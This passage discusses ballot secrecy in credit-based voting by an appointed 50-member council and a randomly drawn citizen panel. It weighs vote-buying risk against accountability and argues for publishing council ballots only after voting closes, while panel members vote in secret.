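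Publishing the ballots has a real drawback, because it lets vote buyers and trading partners check that a member voted as agreed. This is less serious with a council of 50 than with thousands of citizens, because the council's terms of appointment can require members to declare gifts and outside income, and journalists can examine all 50 ballots. If a representative of a privacy group spent most of her credits on a rule about erotic fiction, someone would probably ask her why. The organiser should still publish the ballots only after voting closes, so that members cannot adjust their votes in response to their colleagues' votes.

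Members of a randomly drawn panel should vote in secret, as citizens do. They resemble the population, but nobody chose them or can vote them out, so publishing their ballots would expose them to pressure without making them answerable to anyone.
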